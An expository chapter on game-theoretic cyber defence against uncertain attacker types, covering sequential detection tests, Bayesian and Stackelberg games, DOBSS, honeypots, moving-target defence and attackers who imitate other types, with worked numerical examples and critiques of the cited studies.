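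An equilibrium does exist in the third setting, where q is 0.001 and F is only 0.08. False alarms do so little harm there that the defender decides after a single hit. The spy's income is then 100θ1(1 − 0.99θ1), which is highest at a rate of about 0.5. Deciding after one hit is also the defender's best reply to that rate. Bao and colleagues describe such cases as rare. They looked only for pure equilibria, so the first two settings may still have equilibria in which the players randomise, as the reset game did.

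### Letting the evidence decide when to stop

In the second version of the game, the defender decides after every hit whether to classify the attacker or keep watching. Its best policy is a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald set out in 1947. The defender updates its estimate of the probability that the attacker is a spy after each hit. It decides on "spammer" if the probability falls to a lower threshold and "spy" if it reaches an upper one, and keeps watching while the probability is between them.

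The updates are simplest in terms of odds, the belief divided by one minus the belief. A hit on the file server multiplies the odds by θ1/θ0, and a hit on the mail server multiplies them by (1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0). In the first setting, the equilibrium rate is about 0.244 and the thresholds are 0.007 and 0.773, so the two multipliers are 2.44 and 0.84. One possible run goes as follows:

| Period | Server hit | Belief that the attacker is a spy |
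| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 1.0% |
| 1 | File | 2.4% |
| 2 | Mail | 2.0% |
| 3 | File | 4.8% |
| 4 | File | 11.0% |
| 5 | File | 23.1% |
| 6 | Mail | 20.2% |
| 7 | File | 38.1% |
| 8 | File | 60.1% |
| 9 | File | 78.6%, so the defender decides on "spy" |

If the defender had to decide at once, the cut-off would be a belief of 0.29, where a missed spy and a false alarm have the same expected loss. If the defender can keep watching, it waits over a wide range of beliefs instead of using one cut-off.

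The flexible watch, a sequential test, removes much of the reward for attacking at full rate. A spy who hit the file server every time earned 15.7 against the fixed watch of 17 periods, but earns only 6.8 against the sequential test, which exposes the spy after seven hits in a row. As the defender's expected rate changes, the spy's best rate now moves gradually from above it to below it, so the two are usually equal at some point.

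| q | F | Spy's equilibrium rate, fixed watch | Spy's equilibrium rate, flexible watch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 10 | None | 0.244 |
| 0.1 | 10 | None | 0.146 |
| 0.001 | 0.08 | About 0.5 | Not reported |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Not reported | None |

The last row shows that a flexible watch doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, although Bao and colleagues say that such exceptions were hard to find.

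Many spies still escape. In the first setting, a spy begins with three hits on the mail server 43% of the time, and by then the defender has stopped watching. Stopping this early is sensible only because spies are rare. When the defender believes there is a 0.7% chance that the attacker is a spy, it loses 0.17 on average by letting the attacker go.

### Spies who count and spammers who wander

The spy in this game chooses one rate for hitting the file server and keeps to it, with each hit independent of the last. Bao and colleagues justify the independence by proving that, for a given average number of hits, independent hits are the hardest pattern to distinguish from a spammer's. They assume a constant rate mainly for simplicity.

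A spy who knew the fixed rule could evade it by counting periods. With a watch of 17 periods and a threshold of six, the spy could hit the file server in the first five periods, stay on the mail server for the next twelve, and then return to the file server for good. The defender would always decide on "spammer", and the spy would earn about 89 instead of 20. Bao and colleagues point out that a real defender would probably reconsider after such an abrupt change. But then the defender could never stop watching, and the model doesn't lower the defender's payoff for watching an attacker already dismissed as a spammer.

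The defender also has to know the spammer's fixed habit accurately. If spammers actually hit the file server 20% of the time instead of 10%, the share the defender mistakes for spies rises from 0.5% to 10.6%. Nearly all attackers are spammers in this setting, so the extra false alarms alone would outweigh what the defender hoped to gain by watching. Spammers might also adapt. If the defender treats suspected spies more harshly, spammers have a reason to avoid the file server, which would make spies easier to recognise.

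A wrong prior does less harm at the upper threshold than at the lower one. If the defender underestimates the odds of a spy by a factor of ten, three more hits on the file server offset the error. But a defender who puts the probability of a spy at 0.1% instead of 1% starts below the lower threshold of 0.7% and never watches.

### When the suspect may be a legitimate user

Bao's defender knows that it faces an attacker, but Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, model a defender who doesn't know whether a user is legitimate or adversarial. They note that the two can look alike. For example, an attacker may use the anonymity network Tor to smuggle out data, while an employee may use it to keep traffic confidential. They also cite a 2018 study in which US companies took an average of 197 days to detect a breach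 and 69 days to contain it. In 69 days, the miner who earns 2 a day would make 138.

The defender also has a type, sophisticated or primitive, which the attacker doesn't know. A sophisticated defender detects attacks more reliably. The game runs through several stages, and each player sees the other's action one stage late.

After each stage, the players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as the firm did after noticing an upload. Suppose the defender believes with probability 0.2 that the user is adversarial, and that adversarial users request higher access rights with probability 0.8 and legitimate users with probability 0.3. A request then raises the defender's belief to 0.4. Bayes' rule is undefined after an action that neither type should take, so Huang and Zhu return the belief to its original value in that case.

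The model keeps the calculation manageable by basing the defender's beliefs only on the current state of the system, such as the user's access level, rather than the whole record of past actions. The defender then treats all combinations of actions that lead to the same state as one observation. This saves memory but discards evidence, since two users may reach the same access level in very different ways.

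The equilibrium is hard to compute because beliefs run forwards in time and strategies run backwards. Huang and Zhu's algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Assign a belief to every state at every stage.
2. Work back from the last stage to the first, finding each type's best strategy under those beliefs and counting future payoffs.
3. Work forward from the first stage, updating the beliefs with these strategies.
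4. Stop if no type could gain more than a small amount ε by deviating under the new beliefs. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

Huang and Zhu's 2018 chapter on cyber deception concludes that no equilibrium exists if such a process does not converge. That does not follow, because the process can circle around an equilibrium without reaching it. In the reset game, the defender and the targeted attacker would keep reacting to each other in this way, even though the game has an equilibrium in randomised strategies.

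### A chemical plant under attack

Huang and Zhu apply the game to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a benchmark for industrial control. The attacker wants to make the plant run badly for a long time without setting off an alarm, since a shutdown would reveal the attack.

| Stage | User's choice | Defender's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | Email employees, managers or fake profiles | Train employees, managers or nobody |
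| Access rights | Request higher rights or do nothing | Permit or restrict |
| Sensors | Send encrypted or unencrypted commands | Monitor everything or only part of the traffic |

The fake profiles belong to people who do not exist, so a legitimate user has no reason to write to them. Attackers need encryption to hide malicious commands from partial monitoring, but legitimate users also prefer it for privacy, so it is a much weaker clue.

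At the last stage, an attacker becomes more cautious as the defender becomes more suspicious. In a hand calculation with this stage's payoff structure, suppose the defender's payoff is 60 if an attack goes unnoticed and 80 if it is caught, and complete monitoring lowers the payoff by 5. If fewer than a quarter of users are adversarial, complete monitoring loses the defender more than it gains, so every adversarial user attacks. If half are adversarial, each attacks half the time, and if all are, each attacks a quarter of the time. In both cases, 25% of users attack on average. An attacker who holds back sends unencrypted commands, which do no harm but look unusual because legitimate users always encrypt theirs.

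Huang and Zhu estimate the plant's losses by simulating false readings from two sensors. In one run, the attacker doubles both readings, loses access to one sensor after 6 hours and loses the other after 36. The plant takes about 16 hours to recover partially from the first manipulation, and about 13 hours to return to normal after the second ends. Damage therefore continues after eviction, so a defender who counts only the hours of control will wait too long to evict the attacker.

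The simulated game gives these results:

- A sophisticated defender earns up to 56% more than a primitive one.
- Keeping the attacker from gathering useful intelligence before the attack raises the defender's payoff by up to 41% and lowers the attacker's by up to 38%.
- A sophisticated defender does best when both sides know each other's types. Not knowing the user's type costs it up to $55,570, but if it can also hide its own type, the loss falls to $35,570.

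The last change reduces the loss by 36%. Huang and Zhu report a reduction of 64%, but that figure is the new loss as a share of the old one. The percentages depend on payoffs that the researchers chose for phishing, training and detection, and they say the main challenge of their approach is identifying real payoffs.

In the simulation, updating generally brings the defender's belief closer to the truth, especially when the prior is badly wrong. Bayes' rule guarantees this on average if the defender knows how each type behaves, so the simulation doesn't test whether real defenders would learn this well.

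The advice to start from equal probabilities when no data exist is risky in an office where almost everyone is legitimate. If one user in a thousand is adversarial, the request for higher rights in the earlier example should raise the defender's belief that the user is adversarial from 0.1% to 0.27%. A defender who started at 50% would end at 73%, and would restrict or investigate many innocent colleagues.

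Knowing more can also hurt a player whose opponent is aware of it. In an exercise in the 2018 chapter, two players get 18.5 each when neither knows which of two equally likely payoff tables applies. If only the first player learns which table applies, and the second knows this, the second switches actions and the first gets only 12. The example is fragile because the 18.5 requires the second player to choose the helpful one of two equally good actions. A defender may therefore prefer to keep its monitoring secret.

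### Watching on a decoy machine

A defender can avoid much of the damage intruders do while being watched by watching them on a honeypot, a machine with nothing of value on it, set up to attract intruders. In the first setting of the spy game, with an expected rate of 0.375, the defender's expected loss is 0.34. More than half of this is harm that the attackers do during the 17 periods of watching. On a honeypot where they can do no harm, the defender would lose only about 0.15 from wrong decisions, plus the honeypot's upkeep. The defender could then also watch for longer.

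*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attacker chooses targets when some of the machines on a network are honeypots, decoys that work only if intruders enter them. Each machine shows high or low activity. A normal machine's activity depends on its work, but a honeypot can be set to show either level. Xu and colleagues find three patterns, depending on the share of honeypots. The figures below come from their formulas, with illustrative payoffs and half of the normal machines showing high activity.

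| Share of honeypots | Attacks on busy machines | Attacks on quiet machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 41% | Always | Always |
| 41% to 55% | 60% of the time | Always |
| Above 55% | 10% of the time | Never |

The defender's best share of honeypots lies at one of the two boundaries. Just below a boundary, the honeypots still attract many intruders, and just above the second one they mainly scare intruders away. A defender who wants to learn about types needs to attract intruders, while one who only wants to protect its normal machines may prefer to scare them away. The model doesn't cover how long to keep an intruder on a honeypot.

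Schneider, Fraunholz and Krohmer (2021), in *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior*, recorded what people did after breaking into honeypots. From October 2018, they ran three decoys on rented cloud servers, protected them with strong passwords to keep out automated attacks, and leaked the login details online to attract humans. One carried out every command it could. The other two sometimes blocked commands or answered with an insult, in the hope that intruders would stay longer and reveal more.

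| Decoy | Sessions | Median length | Sessions with at most one command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allows all commands | 149 | 235 seconds | 50 |
| Blocks and insults, with probabilities from earlier research | 67 | 170 seconds | 15 |
| Allows, blocks or insults with equal probability | 14 | 119 seconds | 1 |

In 113 of the 230 sessions, the intruder typed no more than 15 commands. A defender who needs a long record to tell two types apart often won't get one. The software ended sessions after about 15 minutes, so the study can't show how long the more persistent intruders would have stayed.

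Schneider and colleagues found no session in which blocking or insulting produced useful new information, and most intruders just repeated the command. The researchers learned more by saving the files that intruders downloaded. The third decoy had too few sessions for a reliable comparison. People who try leaked passwords are also probably more curious and less careful than professional spies.

A series of nine sessions, probably by the same person, is hard to fit into any of the models. The intruder first tried to install cryptocurrency mining software, which revealed the account that would have received the coins. That single download was enough to identify the intruder as a miner without a statistical test. When the software failed to run, the intruder tried to gain full control of the machine and then to delete everything on it. Later, the intruder tried to install a desktop and set up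 a firewall that would have blocked every kind of connection except their own.

A defender who had watched only the first session would have expected a quiet miner and might have left the machine running to learn more. On a real server, the attempted deletion could have done far more damage than the mining. The intruder may have wanted to make money from the machine throughout, but its behavior changed as soon as mining failed. Even a defender who has identified the type correctly still has to consider what that type will do when its first plan fails.

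## Choosing one defence against a mix of attacker types

Many defences have to be in place before anyone attacks, so the defender must choose them without knowing which type of attacker will come. A firm that can check only one of two machines each night needs an inspection policy that holds up against every possible type. Attackers may also learn the policy by observing it.

A Stackelberg game represents this situation. The defender first commits to a policy, which may be random. The attacker sees the policy, but not the result of each random draw, and responds. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender doesn't know the attacker's type. Each type responds in its own way, and the defender chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss given those responses.

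### One inspection and two machines

Suppose the nightly inspection covers a server with probability c and a laptop with probability 1 − c. An attacker who picks the inspected machine gains nothing and does no damage. Otherwise the payoffs are as follows:

| Attacker | Gain on the server | Gain on the laptop | Cost to the firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miner | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Credential thief | 1 | 5 | 6 |

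The miner expects 4(1 − c) from the server and c from the laptop, and so prefers the server while c is below 0.8. The thief expects 1 − c from the server and 5c from the laptop, and so prefers the laptop once c is above 1/6. Between these two values, the miner attacks the server and the thief attacks the laptop. If the attacker is a miner with probability q, the firm's expected loss is

2q(1 − c) + 6(1 − q)c.

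Raising c protects the firm from miners but exposes it to thieves. The loss changes by 6 − 8q for each unit of c, so raising c reduces the loss only if q is above 0.75. The best c is therefore the lowest in the range, 1/6, when q is below 0.75, and the highest, 0.8, when q is above 0.75. Values outside this range are worse because both types then attack the machine that the firm rarely inspects.

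A small change in belief can greatly change the best policy. A firm that raises its estimate of q from 0.74 to 0.76 should go from inspecting the server one night in six to inspecting it four nights in five. At exactly 0.75, the firm expects to lose 1.5 under either policy or any policy in between.

If the firm knew the type before choosing, it would set c at 0.8 against a miner and lose 0.4, or at 1/6 against a thief and lose 1. At q = 0.75 its average loss would be 0.55, so knowing the type is worth 0.95. As in the wiping game, this value is highest at the belief where the defender switches policies.

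### Ties and the value of commitment

At c = 1/6, the thief expects 5/6 from either machine. The calculation assumes that the thief attacks the laptop, where the firm loses 1 on average, rather than the server, where it would lose 5. This follows the usual tie-breaking rule that an attacker with several equally good responses picks the one best for the defender. Game theorists call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

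The rule favours the defender, but Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* that the defender can normally enforce it with a tiny change of policy. At c = 0.17, the thief strictly prefers the laptop, and the firm loses 1.02. If the firm errs slightly in the other direction and sets c = 0.16, the thief prefers the server, and the firm loses 5.04.

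Such a nudge works only if the attacker can see it. Suppose the firm knows it faces a thief but keeps its inspection rate secret. In equilibrium c is still 1/6, but the thief attacks each machine half the time, because otherwise the firm would inspect the more likely target every night. The firm loses 3 on average. If the firm makes its policy visible, it can draw the thief to the laptop, which it inspects five nights in six, and cut the average loss to about 1.

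Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) give an example in *Playing Games for Security* in which the leader earns 2 if both sides choose at once, 3 if it commits to an action that would otherwise never be sensible, and 3.5 if it commits to a coin toss between its two actions. But commitment doesn't help in the inspection game at q = 0.75. The firm loses 1.5 with or without it, because any change in c that helps against one type hurts just as much against the other.

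### Why many types are hard to handle

The firm could also have found its best policy by listing every combination of responses, finding the values of c that produce each one, and comparing the lowest losses. At q = 0.75, this gives:

| Miner attacks | Thief attacks | Values of c | Lowest expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server | Server | Up to 1/6 | 2.5 |
| Server | Laptop | 1/6 to 0.8 | 1.5 |
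| Laptop | Laptop | 0.8 and above | 2.4 |
| Laptop | Server | None | |

L types and Q targets give Q^L combinations, so two types and two targets give four, while 14 types and four targets give about 268 million. If Harsanyi's construction turns the game into a single large payoff table, the table grows just as quickly, because each combination becomes a separate column.

The DOBSS algorithm of Paruchuri and colleagues (the name stands for Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver) avoids building that table. It relies on the fact that a type's best response depends on the defender's policy but not on what other types would do. The algorithm sets up one optimisation problem:

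1. All types face the same policy, whose probabilities are the unknowns.
2. Each type has a yes-or-no variable for every target, and exactly one of them must be "yes".
3. A set of constraints for each type allows "yes" only for a target that is at least as good for that type as any other, given the policy.
4. The objective is the defender's payoff against each type, weighted by that type's probability.
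5. The objective multiplies policy probabilities by yes-or-no variables. Replacing each product with a new variable makes the problem linear, so that standard software can solve it.

With 14 types and four targets, this takes 56 yes-or-no variables instead of 268 million columns. Paruchuri and colleagues prove that it gives the same answer as the expanded game. The problem is still NP-hard (nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly), and the variables can still combine in 268 million ways, but the software can usually discard most of those combinations without examining them.

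In tests of the DOBSS algorithm, a guard patrolled a few houses against robbers of up to 14 types. With two houses and 14 types, the older exact methods took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, the older methods could handle only five types within the half-hour limit, while DOBSS handled 14 in under 400 seconds. Los Angeles International Airport was then testing a security scheduling system built on DOBSS.

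### Moving-target defence

Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense*, extended DOBSS to protect a web application. In a moving-target defence, the defender keeps changing the system so that what attackers have learned about it goes out of date. The application could run in PHP or Python, with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database, giving four configurations. The defender commits to a probability for each configuration, and each type of attacker picks the attack it gains the most from, given those probabilities.

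| Type | Probability | Skills, out of 10 | Attacks available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script kiddie | 0.15 | PHP 4, MySQL 4 | 34 |
| Database hacker | 0.35 | MySQL 10, PostgreSQL 8 | 269 |
| Mainstream hacker | 0.50 | Python 4, PHP 6, MySQL 5 | 48 |

The attacker types differ in what they can do, not in what they want. The attacks come from the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws, and the payoffs are based on the severity scores that experts give each flaw. The defender loses the flaw's impact score, while the attacker's gain also depends on how easy the flaw is to exploit.

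A defender who uses all four configurations equally often gets a payoff of −5. The best policy gets −3.25 by splitting its time evenly between the two PostgreSQL configurations and never using MySQL. All three attacker types know how to attack MySQL, but only the database hacker knows PostgreSQL, so adding the MySQL configurations for variety would make the application less secure. The best policy also has a lower average switching cost, at 1 per round compared with 4.25 for the uniform mix, on a scale where the highest cost of a single switch is 10.

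Sengupta and colleagues' treatment of switching costs is less convincing. When they raised the cost of moving between the two PostgreSQL configurations from 2 to 10 and gave costs enough weight, their solver chose the uniform mix. By direct calculation, that mix then costs 5.25 per round and the old policy 5, so the old policy is still safer and still has the lower cost. The solver chose the worse policy because it only estimates how often each switch happens, a limitation they acknowledge.

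They also tested the effect of a wrong prior by varying each type's probability between zero and twice its assumed value. Misjudging the share of database hackers or mainstream hackers did no harm, because the best policy stayed the same. Underestimating script kiddies, the rarest and least skilled type, was harmful. On average, the best policy's extra loss was 6% of the lowest possible loss, compared with 88% for the uniform mix. A defender therefore doesn't need equally good estimates for every type, and the most important estimate may not be the one for the most dangerous attacker.

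A defender can also use the model to decide which flaws to repair first. Finding the best single repair took about three minutes, and finding the best pair took seven hours. In small examples, the best pair didn't always include the best single repair, so a defender can't rely on ranking the repairs individually and making them in that order.

In more recent work, the defender learns about attackers while operating. In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026), the defender protects a group of small energy sources that operate as one plant. It starts with a belief about the attacker's profile and adapts its strategy to what its detectors find. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) covers repeated rounds in which the defender faces several attackers at once, and the attackers'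 types and intensities may be correlated.

### Attackers who imitate another type

A defender who learns from attacks gives attackers a reason to mislead it. Suppose the firm in the inspection game spends one trial night inspecting each machine with probability one half. An honest miner attacks the server and an honest thief attacks the laptop, so a single attack reveals the type. The firm then sets c at 0.8 or 1/6 accordingly. Each type can instead attack the other's favourite machine on the trial night, and return to its own once the firm has fixed its policy:

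| | Gain on the trial night | Gain per night afterwards | Firm's loss per night afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest thief | 2.5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Thief who imitates a miner | 0.5 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Honest miner | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Miner who imitates a thief | 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

Both types gain more from one night under the wrong policy than they give up through the deception, but the gain depends on switching back after the deception. A thief who had to keep attacking the server at c = 0.8 would earn only 0.2 a night, less than by being honest. A firm that keeps watching and changes its policy as soon as an attack contradicts the label can limit the gain to about one night.

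Gan and colleagues show that attackers can still gain from imitating another type when they do have to keep acting like that type. In their example, a ranger protects two areas from a poacher, who loses 1 if caught. Type A gains 3 from a successful raid on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2, while type B gains 1 from either. The ranger's best policy is to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time against type A and half the time against type B. Type A earns 0 on average if it behaves honestly. If it behaves like type B, the ranger patrols area 1 only half the time, and type A earns 1 on average by raiding there.

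The ranger can stop this by tilting the patrol slightly. Type B is indifferent between the two areas under the even patrol, so even a tiny tilt sends it to area 2. This lowers the ranger's payoff against type B only from 0 to −0.005. But a type A who imitates type B now has to raid area 2 as well, and would lose 1/3 on average. Type A therefore does better to be honest, and the ranger earns 0.2475 overall, compared with 0 from the best single patrol policy for both types. The usual rule of resolving every tie in the ranger's favour would have been a mistake here, because it made imitation attractive.

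In general, Gan and colleagues have the defender commit to a menu of policies, one for each type the attacker might appear to be. In the inspection game, the menu of 0.8 for miners and 1/6 for thieves already makes it best for attackers to act as their own type, provided that any who imitate the other type keep acting as that type would. With many types, even finding a near-optimal menu is NP-hard, but the problem is manageable when the number of types is small and fixed.

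Attackers may also be able to invent a type and act as if they belonged to it. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker who misleads a learning defender normally leads it to a maximin strategy, the one a defender would choose if it assumed the worst and learned nothing. In the inspection game, a thief can behave as if the laptop were worth only slightly more than the server. The firm then settles just below c = 0.5, and the thief, still acting as that type, attacks the laptop and earns almost 2.5 a night instead of 0.83. A defender who had no information and assumed that the attacker wanted to do as much damage as possible would choose c = 0.5, the maximin strategy. The defender can again benefit from committing in advance to how it will use what it learns. The paper gives a fast algorithm for finding the best such policy,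 and a rougher method for a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's payoffs.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) examines which false payoffs would benefit the attacker most. Nguyen and Sinha (2022), in *The Art of Manipulation*, study attackers who spread the deception over several steps while the defender keeps learning. This matters for a firm that keeps monitoring attackers, because an attacker who expects the firm to revise its policy can plan for the revisions.

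### Policies that need no exact prior

A firm that can neither trust its prior nor learn safely can choose a policy that limits its loss whatever the attacker's type. The inspection game has several such policies. The last column gives each policy's regret, which is the firm's extra loss from not knowing the type, for whichever type makes it larger.

| c | Loss to a miner | Loss to a thief | Largest regret |
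| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/6 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.27 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.325 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At c = 0.25, the firm expects to lose 1.5 to either type, so its expected loss doesn't depend on q. No other policy has a smaller worst-case expected loss. If half the attackers are miners, a firm that knew this would expect to lose 1.33, only 0.17 less, while a firm that wrongly believed 90% were miners would choose c = 0.8 and expect to lose 2.6.

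A firm that minimises its largest regret chooses c = 0.325 instead. This policy accepts a larger loss to thieves, because a thief causes a large loss even when the firm knows it faces one. Which policy is better depends on whether the firm cares more about limiting its worst-case loss or about how far its choice falls short of the best one for the attacker it faces.

Both policies still assume that the firm knows what each type gains. A firm that assumes even less would choose c = 0.5, the maximin policy, which caps the loss at 3. This is a poor choice if the firm is fairly sure that its attackers are miners or thieves, because a little knowledge of the possible types halves the worst loss.

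Raising c above 1/6 also protects the firm against errors in the payoffs. If the laptop is worth only 4 to the thief, not 5, the thief prefers the server at c = 1/6 and the firm loses 5. At c = 0.25, the thief still prefers the laptop and the loss stays at 1.5.

Attackers may also choose imperfectly, as in quantal response models, where they pick better options more often but not always. A thief who finds both machines equally attractive would then attack each half the time, so at c = 1/6 the firm would lose 3 instead of 1. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) combines such a model with deception by the defender, to protect the defender if its model of the attacker is wrong.

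### Advanced, opportunistic and insider attackers

*VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) applies a Bayesian Stackelberg game to the search for unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. The defender is an AI model that must decide which parts of the code to examine, with which tools and for how long. The attacker may be an advanced persistent threat (a skilled group that stays hidden for a long time), an opportunist or an insider. Each type takes the path through the code with the highest payoff for it, and a program derived from DOBSS divides the search budget to limit the expected damage. After each round, the AI model updates its estimates of where the flaws are, and the program divides the remaining budget again.

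The main test replayed 847 known flaws from 2019 to 2025 on older versions of the kernel. The score is the number of confirmed flaws per unit of budget, weighted by severity.

| Method | Score | Hours to the first confirmed flaw | False alarms reaching human reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCAO | 1.13 | 3.2 | 15.1% |
| Several AI agents without the game | 0.81 | 5.1 | 24.6% |
| Static analysis only | 0.59 | 9.7 | 47.3% |
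| Random test inputs (fuzzing) only | 0.42 | 8.4 | 31.4% |

The comparison with the other AI agents is the most informative because they also use AI to direct the search. Replacing the game with a standard trial-and-error method for dividing the budget lowered the score by 21%, and freezing the beliefs about flaws lowered it by 31%.

These results support the game as a way to divide a budget, but they give little evidence about the three attacker types. Mishra doesn't report results by type or test a version with only one type, which might have done just as well. The method also updates its estimate of the attacker's type from observed attack patterns, but the test replayed old flaws, so there were no real attackers to observe. The flaws were public, so some may have been in the AI model's training data, although the same would be true of the other AI agents.

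### Attackers who differ in what they know

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, compare attackers with the same goal but different knowledge of the defence. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of step-by-step choices in which chance affects the result of each step. The attacker is already in the network and moves towards a valuable target. The defender doesn't know where the attacker is and can protect only a few nodes. An informed attacker sees which nodes are protected. A blind one considers every node equally likely to be protected. A third kind has a belief about which nodes are protected. The defender can't observe that belief, so it minimises the attacker's average success over many simulated beliefs.

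Attackers can advance only until the defender returns, which happens at a random time. At the rates used in the tests, an attacker has a 2/3 chance of completing each further step. If no protected node lies on the path, the attacker therefore completes a two-step path 44% of the time and a five-step path only 13% of the time.

The researchers tested the model on maps of possible attacks on real systems. On the map of the MiR100, an industrial transport robot, the best defence was the same for all three kinds of attacker. Most routes pass through a few bottlenecks, so knowing more helps an attacker little. With five protected nodes, attackers succeeded 2.5% of the time against this defence, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded the shortest paths.

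In Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application, the best defence did by contrast depend on what the attacker knew, because there are four largely separate routes to the targets and no node blocks them all. With five protected nodes, attackers succeeded 9% of the time against the best defence and 27.5% of the time when the defender guarded the shortest paths. A defender may therefore want to check how many separate routes the network has before trying to find out what attackers know.

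The tests assume that a protected node always catches an attacker who enters it. Kouam and Rass also rule out random placement, because they think organisations find it hard to carry out. This restriction can weaken the defence. In a small example from their paper, the defender can protect one node, and two short paths each succeed with probability 0.8. An attacker who sees the protected node takes the other path and succeeds 80% of the time. The defender could instead choose at random between the two paths, protecting a node on each half the time. An attacker who could learn these frequencies but not the current placement would then succeed only 40% of the time.
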